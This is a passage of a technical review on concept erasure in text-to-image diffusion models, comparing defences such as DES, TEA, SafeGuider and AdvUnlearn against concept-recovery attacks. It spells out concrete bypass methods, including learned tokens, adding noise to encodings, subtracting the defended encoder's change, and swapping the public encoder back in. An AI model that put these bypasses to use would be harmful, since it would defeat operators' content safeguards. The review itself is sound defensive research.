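AEGIS (Li et al., February 2026) argues that defences also need a better target. ESD steers the model away from its response to one word, and that word may be far from the centre of the concept. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the model's noise estimates for "nudity" and four related words before and after erasure. The estimates for "nudity" and its near-synonym "naked" changed considerably, while those for three looser associations changed little.

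AEGIS therefore optimises the target as well as the attack. It looks for an input $p'$ to the original model that minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,p') - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,p)\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,p') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,p)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The original model's response to $p'$ should therefore be close to both models' responses to the concept's name $p$. ESD's formula then steers away from $p'$ instead of $p$. The team describes $p'$ as an approximation to the concept's centre. The formula doesn't refer to the looser associations, so experiments are needed to show whether $p'$ covers them.

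AEGIS preserves other images by penalising the distance between the new weights and the original ones, so it needs no list of ordinary prompts. When the penalty's gradient conflicts with the erasure, AEGIS removes the conflicting part. RACE's weight penalty had no such correction, which may be why RACE lost so much protection.

In a first test on nudity, changing the training target reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76.05% to 26.06% against ESD and from 64.79% to 5.63% against AdvUnlearn. The target seems to matter a great deal, since the success rate against ESD fell by 50 points even though ESD's training includes no attacks on the input.

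The 64.79% baseline for AdvUnlearn matches the figure that Zhang and colleagues published for AdvUnlearn in the U-Net, a version they had rejected in favour of the text encoder. The text encoder version's rate was 21.13%. Comparing methods within the U-Net is fair if the aim is to measure the new target's effect, but the improvement over the version that AdvUnlearn's developers recommend is about 15 points, not 59.

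### Attacks that the training did not use

A defence may do well against the attack it was trained against and fail against another. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn against three attacks that produce text and one that learns a token. PEZ and PH2P both search for text that matches a target image. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | PEZ | PH2P | Learned token |
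|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 2 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Church | 6 | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| Parachute | 14 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Tench | 4 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| Garbage truck | 8 | 4 | 6 | 44 |

The learned token did best on every concept. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is unsurprising, because the token can take any value and because Textual Inversion can represent objects that a model has never seen. The first reason is sound, but the second does not apply to AdvUnlearn. Its denoiser is identical to the original and can certainly still draw churches, so the attack did not need to teach it anything.

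Nguyen and colleagues make the objection more forcefully. They tested several defences against a learned-token attack and UnlearnDiffAtk, using objects, Van Gogh's style, three celebrities and three well-known characters. Each cell gives the learned token's success rate, then UnlearnDiffAtk's, in percent.

| Method | Objects | Van Gogh | Celebrities | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84 / 74 | 86 / 82 | 91 / 86 | 97 / 94 |
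| RACE | 74 / 17 | 82 / 6 | 78 / 47 | 95 / 6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 76 / 18 | 83 / 3 | 77 / 52 | 95 / 3 |
| DUO | 65 / 62 | 74 / 67 | 73 / 67 | 92 / 89 |
| STEREO | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 5 |
| SuMa | 12 / 8 | 5 / 7 | 9 / 18 | 17 / 19 |

DUO edits the concept out of pictures and trains the model to prefer the edited versions. It does not train on attacks. Its developers designed it to remove unsafe content, which may explain its poor results here.

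RACE and AdvUnlearn stopped most of the text attacks on Van Gogh and the characters but had little effect on attacks that used learned tokens. STEREO resisted both kinds of attack throughout but greatly reduced image quality. SuMa was slightly less robust than STEREO and reduced image quality much less, except on the characters.

STEREO and SuMa, however, both train on tokens from Textual Inversion, and the test used the same technique with different example pictures. UnlearnDiffAtk is the new attack for them, and their low rates against it show that protection against learned tokens carried over to typed prompts. For RACE and AdvUnlearn, protection against typed prompts did not carry over to learned tokens.

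Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures to RACE and AdvUnlearn erasing the kind of tokens that UnlearnDiffAtk finds, which do not cover the whole concept. But neither defence limits its inner search to existing words. RACE adds continuous noise to the encoding, and AdvUnlearn optimises a free vector in front of the concept's name. A more likely explanation is that their searches do not go as far as SuMa's. RACE takes ten steps and stays within a small bound around the name's encoding, and AdvUnlearn takes 30 steps with the name still in the prompt. SuMa's inversion search runs for 500 steps and starts again after each erasure, which pushes it towards inputs that the previous round missed.

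Estimates of AdvUnlearn's vulnerability to learned tokens vary widely. A learned token recovered Van Gogh's style in 28% of cases in its developers' tests, 54.88% in those of Saha and colleagues, and 83% in those of Nguyen and colleagues. The two later teams were presenting competing methods, which may have biased their results but also gave them a strong reason to run the attack at full strength, as a test of a defence should.

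Kim and colleagues answer the objection differently. Because services such as Midjourney mostly take typed prompts, they designed RACE against attacks that produce text and tested it only on those. That is a reasonable aim for a service, but resisting one type of text attack does not show that a model resists others. Prompts rewritten by language models later got past both AdvUnlearn (in ReLAPSe) and Receler (in BEAP).

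Pham and colleagues concede that no one can test an erasure method against attacks that do not exist yet. The most robust defences have also not been tested against some existing attacks. For example, Nguyen and colleagues tested SuMa against learned tokens and UnlearnDiffAtk, but not against noise added to the whole prompt encoding.

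## Can encoded prompts be realigned or screened without training on attacks?

Adversarial training is slow because it requires a search for a new attack at every update. Several teams avoid this search. Some retrain the text encoder on ordinary prompts, including ones that ask for the unwanted concept. Others leave the encoder unchanged and check or clean its output before it reaches the denoiser. Both approaches rely on the protection extending from the training prompts to inputs not used in training.

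Most of this work targets nudity, and the success rates are for that concept unless another is named.

### Moving unsafe prompts somewhere else

*SafeText* has the simplest objective. Write $\tau_0$ for the original text encoder and $\tau$ for the retrained one. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\,\in\,\text{safe}}\,\lVert \tau(p) - \tau_0(p)\rVert \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p\,\in\,\text{unsafe}}\,\big|\cos\big(\tau(p), \tau_0(p)\big)\big|,$$

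using 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts. The first term keeps the encodings of safe prompts where they were. The second turns the encoding of each unsafe prompt until it is at right angles to its old direction. Nothing in the objective says where the encoding should end up, as long as it leaves.

The team chose to change the encodings' direction because of an experiment on the unmodified model. They rotated or lengthened the vectors encoding unsafe prompts, moving them the same distance with each method. At a distance of 20, rotation removed 99.3% of the exposed body parts that a detector had found in the images, and lengthening removed 35.7%.

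After retraining, the same measure fell by at least 98.4% on four collections of unsafe prompts and against three attacks that produce typed text. One of these attacks, SneakyPrompt, queries the defended model while it searches, so it could adapt to the defense.

Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, give each unsafe prompt a destination. Their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), pairs every unsafe training prompt with the safe prompt whose encoding is least similar to it. The pairs have no connection in meaning, and several unsafe prompts share a sentence about zebras gathering at sunset. Even these distant safe encodings turned out to be slightly similar to $n$, the encoding of the concept's name. DES therefore subtracts some of that direction from the safe encoding $s$ to get the target

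$$t = s - \alpha\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}.$$

The encoder then learns to point the unsafe prompt towards $t$. Other loss terms keep safe prompts close to their old encodings and move the concept's name to the encoding of an empty prompt. Moving the name is meant to stop attacks such as Ring-A-Bell, which extract a concept vector from the encoder. (An attacker can still extract that vector from the public CLIP encoder, but the resulting text has to pass through the changed one.)

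Most of the protection comes from the subtraction. Sending unsafe prompts to the least similar safe prompts without the subtraction left an attack success rate of 38.50%. Adding the subtraction at the chosen strength lowered the rate to 0.52%.

That 0.52% is DES's headline result for Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over four public collections of attack prompts that were written without searching against DES. The same prompts succeeded 78.04% of the time on the undefended model. When UnlearnDiffAtk had access to the defended model, it succeeded in 18.31% of cases, about 35 times the headline rate. The 18.31% figure is a better guide to what an attacker who knows about the defence could do with typed text, though it is still far below the 95.78% that UnlearnDiffAtk reached on the undefended model.

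Ahn and Jung report an attack success rate of 9.47% for DES on FLUX.1, averaged over five collections. *TEA* reports a much higher rate on FLUX.1-dev, averaging 31.78% over three of the same attacks, compared with 9.12% in Ahn and Jung's results. Most of the gap comes from Ring-A-Bell, which succeeded 11.21% of the time in Ahn and Jung's test and 65.82% in the later one, even though it succeeded less often on the undefended model there. *TEA* presents a competing method, and its team do not state whether they trained DES's encoders for FLUX or transferred them from another model, as they did with their own.

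### A game between the encoder and a classifier

Text Encoder Alignment (TEA) uses pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the concept. For churches, a pair might be "a church beside a village pond" and "a barn beside a village pond". A language model writes five harmless versions of each concept prompt. The team used 250 pairs for nudity and 100 for a painter's style.

The training is a game between the text encoder and a small network called a discriminator. The discriminator takes the encoder's output vector $h$ at one position and returns $D(h)$, an estimate of the probability that the vector came from a concept prompt. The program alternates between two updates:

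1. It trains the discriminator to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, by minimising $-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{concept}}\log D(h) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\log\big(1 - D(h)\big)$.
2. It holds the discriminator fixed and trains the encoder to make concept prompts look harmless, by minimising $L_{\text{adv}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{concept}}\log\big(1 - D(h)\big)$.

If the game goes well for the encoder, the discriminator ends up guessing. The encoder could get there cheaply by giving every prompt the same encoding, which would ruin the model. A preservation loss prevents this by comparing each vector of a harmless prompt with the one that the original encoder produces for it:

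$$L_{\text{pres}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\,1 - \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\,\big], \qquad L_{\text{encoder}} = \lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{pres}}L_{\text{pres}}.$$

The discriminator always receives the current encoder's vectors for harmless prompts. An earlier design used the original encoder's vectors, but the discriminator quickly became so accurate that its gradients no longer helped the encoder improve.

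TEA also aligns every word in the prompt, including "village" and "pond", which appear in both versions. This is useful because the encoder's layers mix information between positions, so in the concept prompt the vector for "pond" also carries some information about the church. Aligning only the words that named the concept raised the success rate of MMA-Diffusion's prompts from 1.20% to 28.30%.

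The harmless prompts give the discriminator examples of what is safe, but they are not replacements, as UCE's substitutes are. The team checked this by deleting the unwanted word from each prompt instead of replacing it, which would turn the church prompt into "a village pond". The average success rate rose only from 1.14% to 2.50%.

The procedure takes about five seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a test with ten erased celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered a recognisable face in two of 50 images (4%), compared with three (6%) for both DES and AdvUnlearn.

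### What TEA's bound assumes

The TEA team support their design with a proof. Let $r(z)$ be the probability that the denoiser draws the concept when it receives the encoding $z$. Let $R_{\text{concept}}$ be the average of $r$ over the encodings of concept prompts, and $R_{\text{harmless}}$ the average for harmless ones. Then

$$R_{\text{concept}} \le R_{\text{harmless}} + g, \qquad g = \max_{\eta}\,\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{concept}}[\eta(z) = 1] - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{harmless}}[\eta(z) = 1]\big|.$$

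Here $\eta$ stands for any yes-or-no classifier from some chosen set. The gap $g$ is the largest difference between the share of concept encodings and the share of harmless encodings that one of these classifiers flags. (In the paper, $g$ appears as half of a quantity called the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence.)

Suppose harmless prompts produce a church 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 30% of the concept encodings and 26% of the harmless ones. The gap is four percentage points, so concept prompts can produce a church at most 5% of the time.

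For any threshold between 0 and 1, testing whether $r(z)$ is above it is a yes-or-no classifier, so the shares of the two groups above the threshold differ by at most $g$. The average of $r$ over a group equals the group's share above the threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the two groups' averages also differ by at most $g$.

The bound assumes that inputs come from a fixed pool of prompts, and it limits the average risk over that pool. If one prompt in 1,000 still reliably produces a church and the others never do, the average risk is 0.1%, but an attacker needs only that one prompt.

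A learned token embedding does not meet the assumption, because it is found by searching for such exceptions among vectors that match no text. The inequality would still hold if we added learned tokens to the pool, but $g$ might then be as large as 1, and the bound would rule nothing out. TEA trains only on typed prompts, so its training gives no reason to expect a small $g$ for learned tokens.

Sentence-level noise is further outside the bound, because the denoiser then receives an encoding that the text encoder did not produce. An attacker who can submit any encoding achieves a success rate of

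$$\max_z\, r(z),$$

and the encoder's weights do not appear in this expression. The proof relies on $r$ staying the same throughout training, which it does because TEA leaves the denoiser alone. For the same reason, every encoding that produced a church before the training still produces one afterwards.

Even for typed prompts, the bound does not guarantee a particular success rate. It requires a set of classifiers that includes the threshold tests on $r$, and $r$ depends on the entire denoiser. TEA's discriminator, by contrast, is a two-layer network that processes one position at a time and skips the padding. As a check, the team trained linear classifiers on vectors averaged over the prompt and found that the two groups had become harder to separate. However, a linear classifier can miss differences that affect the denoiser.

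The team also prove that the game has an equilibrium at which the encodings of concept prompts and harmless prompts have the same distribution, so $g$ is zero. The result requires a discriminator of unlimited capacity and an encoder that can merge the two groups without disturbing the harmless one, and it applies only to prompts in the pool.

### Both attacks against a retrained encoder

A learned token passes through the retrained layers, which may neutralise it. The attacker can respond by searching again on the defended model for a vector that these layers still turn into a useful encoding.

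Ahn and Jung report what appears to be such a test. They call the attack "CCE", presumably after *Circumventing Concept Erasure*, the paper that introduced Concept Inversion. The attack succeeded in 5.76% of cases against DES and 6.15% against AdvUnlearn.

These low rates may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defences. The attack succeeded in only 35.13% of cases on the undefended model, even though that model can produce nudity. On an ESD model it succeeded in 18.12% of cases, whereas Chen and colleagues recovered nudity from an ESD model in 85.1% of cases with Concept Inversion. Ahn and Jung write that all their evaluations use publicly available unsafe prompts, so it is unclear whether they learned new tokens on each defended model or reused existing ones. If they reused tokens, their results would show little about an attacker who adapts to the defence.

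Among defences tested against stronger attacks, AdvUnlearn is the closest comparison because it also changes only the text encoder. In tests by two other teams, learned tokens got past it more than half the time. AdvUnlearn was trained against optimised vectors, unlike SafeText, DES and TEA, so we should expect learned tokens to be a serious threat to them as well. For SafeText and TEA this is still a prediction, because their developers tested only attacks that end in typed text, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

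Noise added after the encoder does not even require a search. Suppose the attacker has the original encoder $\tau_0$ and chooses

$$d = \tau_0(p) - \tau(p).$$

Then $\tau(p) + d = \tau_0(p)$, and the denoiser receives the same input as it would without the defence. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, $\tau_0$ is the CLIP encoder, which anyone can download. Beerens and colleagues got past AdvUnlearn's encoder by searching for an encoding, but this shortcut requires no search.

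SafeText, DES and TEA all have this weakness because they leave the denoiser unchanged. None of the three papers reports an attack on the encoding itself. *TEA* concludes from its tests that erasure in the text encoder is more robust than other kinds. That is plausible for typed attacks, which must pass through the encoder, but the conclusion does not extend to attacks that enter after it.

An attacker could not use the shortcut if a developer trained its own text encoder and published only the defended version. The attacker would then have to search for an encoding, as Beerens and colleagues did, but could still run the search against an unmodified denoiser.

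### Checking the encoding before generation

SafeGuider, from Qi and colleagues, uses the finding that the end marker's output vector reflects the meaning of the whole prompt. A three-layer network maps this vector to a safety score between 0 and 1. The team trained the network on about 80% of 19,860 vectors, 9,275 from harmless prompts and 10,585 from attack prompts.

If the safety score is above 0.5, generation continues as usual. Otherwise SafeGuider edits the prompt. It removes each token in turn, encodes what is left, and ranks the tokens by how much their removal raises the score. A beam search, which keeps the six most promising candidates at each stage, then tries removing several tokens together. It looks for a version that scores at least 0.8 and whose end-marker vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original prompt's. If SafeGuider were set up to block churches,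 "a village square with a church at dusk" might become "a village square at dusk". The denoiser receives the encoding of the shortened prompt, so the user still gets a picture.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier missed at most 5.48% of the unsafe prompts in any collection and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Prompts full of odd symbols were the easiest to catch because their vectors differed from those of ordinary text far more than the vectors of fluent unsafe prompts did.

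The 5.48% figure measures only how many prompts the classifier missed, not what happened to those it caught. After editing, the images still contained 7% to 18% of the exposed body parts that the unprotected model had produced. The classifier missed only 0.46% of P4D's prompts, yet about 17% of the detected body parts remained. Some of these may be false detections, but the low bypass rate overstates the protection.

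The encoder processes a learned token before SafeGuider reads the end marker's vector, so the token affects that vector and the classifier might catch it. But an attacker who has the classifier's weights can add its score to the search and look for a token that produces the concept while scoring as safe. Qi and colleagues built this type of attack for typed prompts by adding a term for evading SafeGuider to MMA-Diffusion's loss. They also inserted up to nine extra end markers into the prompt, which did not help the attacker.

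Sentence-level noise is a harder problem for SafeGuider. Its classifier reads only the end-marker vector, which holds 768 of the encoding's 59,136 numbers, so an attacker can leave that vector alone and change the other 76. The SafeGuider paper considers a simpler attack, which replaces the end-marker vector of an unsafe prompt with one from a harmless prompt. A search over the other 76 vectors would have far more freedom than this single fixed substitution. Even if the classifier did flag the encoding, the editing step could do little, because removing words cannot remove noise that did not come from a word.

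### Cleaning the encoding

*Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) places a separate network, the Embedding Sanitizer, between the text encoder and the denoiser. It scores each token in the encoded prompt for harmfulness, then changes high-scoring vectors strongly and low-scoring ones very little. In "a person in a birthday suit", it gives the high score to "suit", a word that is harmless in almost every other context. The operator can also use the scores to see which part of a prompt caused the problem.

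For training, the developer names a target word and a harmless anchor word. A program puts both words into randomly generated sentences to make as many pairs as it needs. For churches, it might generate "an old church" and "an old barn". The sanitizer $S$ learns to turn the encoding of the target prompt $p_t$ into the encoding of the anchor prompt $p_a$:

$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert S\big(\tau_0(p_t)\big) - \tau_0(p_a)\big\rVert^2.$$

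This is close to what DES and TEA do, but a separate module makes the change. An operator can adjust its strength without retraining, for example for customers who have broken the rules before. Qiu and colleagues report that it was more robust than eleven other safeguards on five sets of prompts.

If an operator ran the sanitizer on the encodings that customers submit, it would process any noise added to them, whereas a retrained encoder would not, because the noise enters after it. The sanitizer still might not remove the noise, because it was trained to recognise the encodings of typed sentences, and noise can spread a concept over many positions, each of which might get a low score. A learned token is somewhat closer to the training data, since the text encoder has processed it, but its output vector may still be unlike that of any word in that data.

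Qiu and colleagues designed the module for a closed commercial service. They assume that the attacker prepares prompts locally on an open model and then submits them to the service. This assumption rules out both continuous attacks.

### A learned token as the defence

PromptGuard and PromptSafe protect the model with a learned token embedding that the operator adds to the user's prompt. Both methods optimize the embedding as in Textual Inversion, but to steer the image away from unsafe content.

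A single defensive token could plausibly realign an encoded prompt, since Liu and colleagues found single vectors that overrode the rest of a prompt in ordinary models. But if customers can upload learned tokens, an attacker's token can influence the same encoding, and the attacker can search for it with the operator's defensive token already in the prompt. Sentence-level noise is an even simpler attack, because an attacker who can edit the prompt encoding can subtract the change the defensive token made.

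### Where the limits matter

How much protection these defences give depends on what the developer exposes. Retrained encoders, SafeGuider and Embedding Sanitizer fare differently in each case.

| What users can reach | Retrained encoder (SafeText, DES, TEA) | SafeGuider | Embedding Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt box | Processes every prompt | Checks every prompt | Cleans every prompt |
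| Uploaded token embeddings | Processes the token, which may still work | Checks the token's effect on the end marker | Scores the token's encoded vector |
| Submitted prompt encodings | The encoding goes around it | Can read one of the 77 vectors, but has no words to remove | Can process the encoding, if the operator applies it there |
| The model's weights | The attacker can put the original encoder back | The attacker can leave it out | The attacker can leave it out |

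These methods are most useful for services that accept only typed text, because users cannot bypass the encoder. It is still unclear whether the defences stop stronger typed attacks. The tests of DES and TEA rely on stored prompts and on searches such as UnlearnDiffAtk. AdvUnlearn had also looked safe against UnlearnDiffAtk until ReLAPSe found prompts that worked.

Whether the defences work is least certain for services that accept uploaded tokens. The defences process these tokens, but only the DES results appear to include a test on one. An operator could reduce the risk by accepting only tokens it has checked or by also using an image checker.

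A retrained encoder offers no protection if the operator accepts precomputed encodings. An operator that needs this protection could require customers to send text, then compute the encodings itself.

If a model's weights are published, anyone who has them can remove a retrained encoder by swapping the public one back in. This is as easy as installing the retrained encoder. The TEA team put encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev without further training, and the average attack success rate fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Defences that act during generation, including Dynamic Semantic Steering from April 2026, are just as easy to remove.

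The papers mostly leave out attackers who swap the encoder or add noise to its output. *TEA* assumes that attackers can read the weights and gradients but cannot change the weights, which rules out swapping the encoder. Adding noise to the encoding changes no weights, but the tests do not cover it either. Ahn and Jung write that DES effectively defends open models such as Stable Diffusion, while closed models may not benefit directly, by which they mean that outsiders cannot install their encoder in a closed system. But the defense is more secure in a closed model, because the company can make sure every prompt goes through the defended encoder, which it cannot do once it publishes the model.

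## How is robustness measured, and what does it cost in image quality?

Most claims about erased models come down to one number, the attack success rate (ASR). Yin and colleagues calculate it by making one image per prompt and taking

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f\big(G(y_i)\big)\ \text{finds the concept}\,\big].$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the prompts, $G(y_i)$ is the erased model's image for prompt $y_i$, and $f$ is a detector. The bracket is 1 if the detector finds the erased concept and 0 otherwise. The result therefore depends on the prompts, the effort put into the attack, the number of images and the detector.

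### What goes into one percentage

The nudity test in *TEA* uses three collections of attack prompts, which other researchers made with MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, checks each image and gives every detection a confidence between 0 and 1. *TEA* counts an attack as successful if the confidence reaches 0.6. For the MMA-Diffusion prompts it follows an earlier paper and uses 0.45, so a detection with a confidence of 0.5 counts as a success only in that collection.

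The team then averages the three rates with equal weight. The published percentages are consistent with collections of 1,000, 107 and 272 prompts, with one image per prompt. If those sizes are right, one image from the Ring-A-Bell collection moves the average by 0.31 percentage points, and one from MMA-Diffusion moves it by 0.03.

The choice of detector can matter more than the threshold. The team found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs among the FLUX images that NudeNet had flagged. They checked the same images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety. For the MMA-Diffusion prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the unmodified FLUX.1-dev's images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.50%. Ring-A-Bell's success rate against TEA on FLUX was 48.10% when measured with NudeNet and 16.46% with LlavaGuard. NudeNet wrongly flagged some images, but LlavaGuard may also have missed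 some nudity, and only human labels could show how much each contributed to the gap.

The attack budget includes both the length of the search and the number of images the attacker may try. If each image has an independent chance $p$ of showing the concept, the chance of at least one success in $k$ images is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 2%, an attacker who generates one image succeeds 2% of the time, and one who generates 100 images succeeds at least once 87% of the time. A paper could report either figure as the model's ASR.

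Results for AdvUnlearn, the defence that trains the text encoder against optimised prompts, show how much these choices can change the reported numbers. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) also tested it in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The table compares three papers' results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with success rates in percent.

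| Paper | Model | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TEA* | Original | 98.13 | 86.40 | – |
| *TEA* | AdvUnlearn | 0.93 | 1.10 | 14.37 |
| Yin and colleagues | Original | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.05 |
| Yin and colleagues | AdvUnlearn | 16.90 | 19.72 | 15.04 |
| Yousaf and colleagues | Original | 98.1 | 82.4 | 17.23 |
| Yousaf and colleagues | AdvUnlearn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.67 |

P4D's success rate against AdvUnlearn ranges from zero to nearly 20% across three papers. Yin and colleagues use 142 prompts and count any body part that NudeNet detects with a confidence of at least 0.45. They took their P4D figure from earlier work with the same settings. That work probably ran the attack on AdvUnlearn's model itself, whereas the other two papers use stored prompts.

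### Stored prompts and fresh attacks

Stored attack prompts come from an earlier search, usually on a different model. Testing with them is quick and tests every defence on the same text. But a defence can pass because the old prompts no longer work, even if a new search would find others that do. A fresh attack runs the search on the defended model, so the attacker can adapt to the defence.

DES did far worse when UnlearnDiffAtk searched for new prompts against it than when it was tested with stored ones. GLoCE, which adds a small module to the denoiser for each erased concept, also looks weaker under a new search. In *TEA*'s test of GLoCE with ten erased celebrities, prompts that named them produced a recognisable face in 5.2% of images, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 38% of cases when it searched against the same model.

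To test a defence against embedding attacks, researchers have to run a new search for a learned token or for noise in the prompt encoding. Stored text prompts are not enough, because all their tokens come from the ordinary vocabulary. New attacks that produce text, like those in TEA's white-box tests, are not enough either.

Against S-GRACE, a defence by Yin and colleagues, none of the three text attacks in their main comparison succeeded in any of 50 cases for garbage trucks. However, they acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to Concept Inversion, which learns a token.

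### A benchmark with learned tokens

*M-ErasureBench*, from December 2025, tests models with erased concepts using typed prompts, learned tokens and starting noise computed from a picture. Its developers used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each class, they generated 150 images from five prompt templates and 30 random seeds, then used the object detector GroundingDINO to check for the erased object.

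They ran the learned-token test in three ways:

- In the white-box setting, they learned each token on the erased model.
- In the black-box setting, they learned it on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and moved it to the erased model.
- In a variant of the black-box setting, they first added slight random noise to the picture from which they learned the token.

The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the erased object.

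| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Stored Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned token, black-box | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned token, black-box with noisy picture | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Learned token, white-box | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

Receler, which trains against learned prompts, appears to withstand every attack except tokens learned on its own model. Tokens learned on the original model did no better than the typed name, but tokens learned on Receler's model raised the average recovery rate from 12.4% to 56.0%. Results also varied widely between classes. Tokens learned on Receler's model recovered dogs in 92.0% of images, compared with 2.0% for the typed name, but recovered birds in only 18.0%.

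The noisy pictures were surprisingly effective. The developers think the noise makes the learned token harder to suppress by shifting its meaning, but they did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, an attacker without access to the erased model's weights can still improve a transferred token with almost no effort.

In the third type of test, the developers computed starting noise from a picture of the erased object, much as TINA does, and generated an image from it. With an empty prompt and noise computed on the erased model, the object reappeared in more than 92% of images for all three methods. As with TINA, these rates do not show that the erased models retained the concept. They still matter to an operator who offers image editing, because a customer could introduce the object by uploading a picture of it.

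The benchmark comes with a defence against this, called IRECE. About a fifth of the way through generation, it uses cross-attention maps to find the parts of the latent that respond most strongly to the concept's name. It marks them in a mask $M$, which is 1 in those places and 0 elsewhere, and replaces them with fresh random noise $\xi$:

$$z_t^{*} = (1 - M)\odot z_t + M\odot \xi,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. The erased model then finishes the picture from $z_t^{*}$. In the white-box test with an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler.

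The developers tested IRECE only on this kind of starting noise and judged image quality from example pictures, without computing an FID. IRECE would probably help less against a learned token. It replaces part of the latent, which removes information that came from the uploaded picture, but a learned token stays in the prompt and keeps steering the denoiser through the remaining steps.

### Comparing defences by attack rate and quality

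*TEA* compares its method with ten others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows a selection of the results, with ASR averaged over the three stored prompt collections. FID and CLIP score were computed on 5,000 images generated from harmless captions.

| Method | Average ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.58 | – | 31.45 |
| ESD | 32.62 | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| SalUn | 4.03 | 36.44 | 28.80 |
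| AdvUnlearn | 1.38 | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| DES | 1.18 | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| TEA | 1.14 | 13.96 | 30.72 |

ESD keeps image quality closest to normal, but about a third of the attacks still succeed against it. SalUn, which retrains the weights most relevant to the concept, stops nearly all of them but has by far the worst FID.

The order of the last three methods means little. If the collections are the sizes the percentages suggest, NudeNet flagged 18 of 1,379 images for TEA, 19 for DES and 25 for AdvUnlearn. TEA's developers also ran the comparison themselves. Because all the prompts were stored, these averages don't measure robustness to learned tokens or noise in the encoding.

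The FID figures have their own limits. To calculate FID, a program passes two sets of images through a classifier network and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Estimating the covariance well requires many images, and small samples raise FID. The same TEA model scores 13.96 with 5,000 images and 46.50 with 1,000.

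FID also depends on which images are used for comparison. *TEA* probably used the original model's own images, since its table gives no FID for that model and one lightly edited model scores only 5.52. The other two papers report FIDs of 14.05 and 17.23 for the original model, so they must have used a different comparison set, presumably real photographs.

### Why a broken model looks robust

The attack success rate (ASR) counts an attack as failed whenever the detector doesn't find the concept, whatever the image shows instead. Suppose an erased model has kept its full ability to draw churches but produces meaningless textures in 60% of its images under attack. If the remaining 40% show churches, the ASR is 40%. A model that always produces good images, but leaves the church out of 60% of them, would get the same score.

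Yin and colleagues tested which parts of S-GRACE were necessary. When they removed the loss term that preserves related prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity fell from 12.68% to zero, but the FID rose from 15.01 to 87.27 and the CLIP score fell from 29.44 to 16.70. Removing the term that keeps each attack token's encoding near its old position had much the same effect, and the team call such models "trivially robust".

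The celebrity test can miss milder damage because it counts an image with no face as a successful erasure. *TEA* therefore also reports how often a face appeared at all. With one celebrity erased, only 70.8% of AdvUnlearn's images contained a face. For ESD, the share was between 66.0% and 73.6% with one, five or ten celebrities erased. At least 96.8% of TEA's images contained a face, so its low recognition rate came mostly from images of other people.

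A test on unrelated prompts would reveal the textures but perhaps not the missing faces, because faces may disappear only when the prompt is close to the erased concept. Researchers also need to check the images from the attacks.

### Losses that FID and CLIP score hide

FID compares the two sets of images as a whole without using the prompts, so it would stay the same if a model's images were all matched to the wrong prompts. CLIP score would detect that mismatch but can miss smaller mistakes. In one example from Yousaf and colleagues, published in July 2026, a safety-trained model got the number and colours of some vases wrong, yet its image had a higher CLIP score than the original model's correct one.

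They checked such details with TIFA, a benchmark of questions about each image, such as how many dogs it shows or what colour a bird's beak is. A vision-language model answered the 25,829 questions, which cover 4,081 prompts. They also used GenEval, which tests whether a model generates the requested objects, colours and numbers of objects. Both scores in the table are percentages, and the GenEval score is an average over four tasks. The ASR is an average over five collections of typed prompts.

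| Method | ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.6 | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| RECE | 18.1 | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
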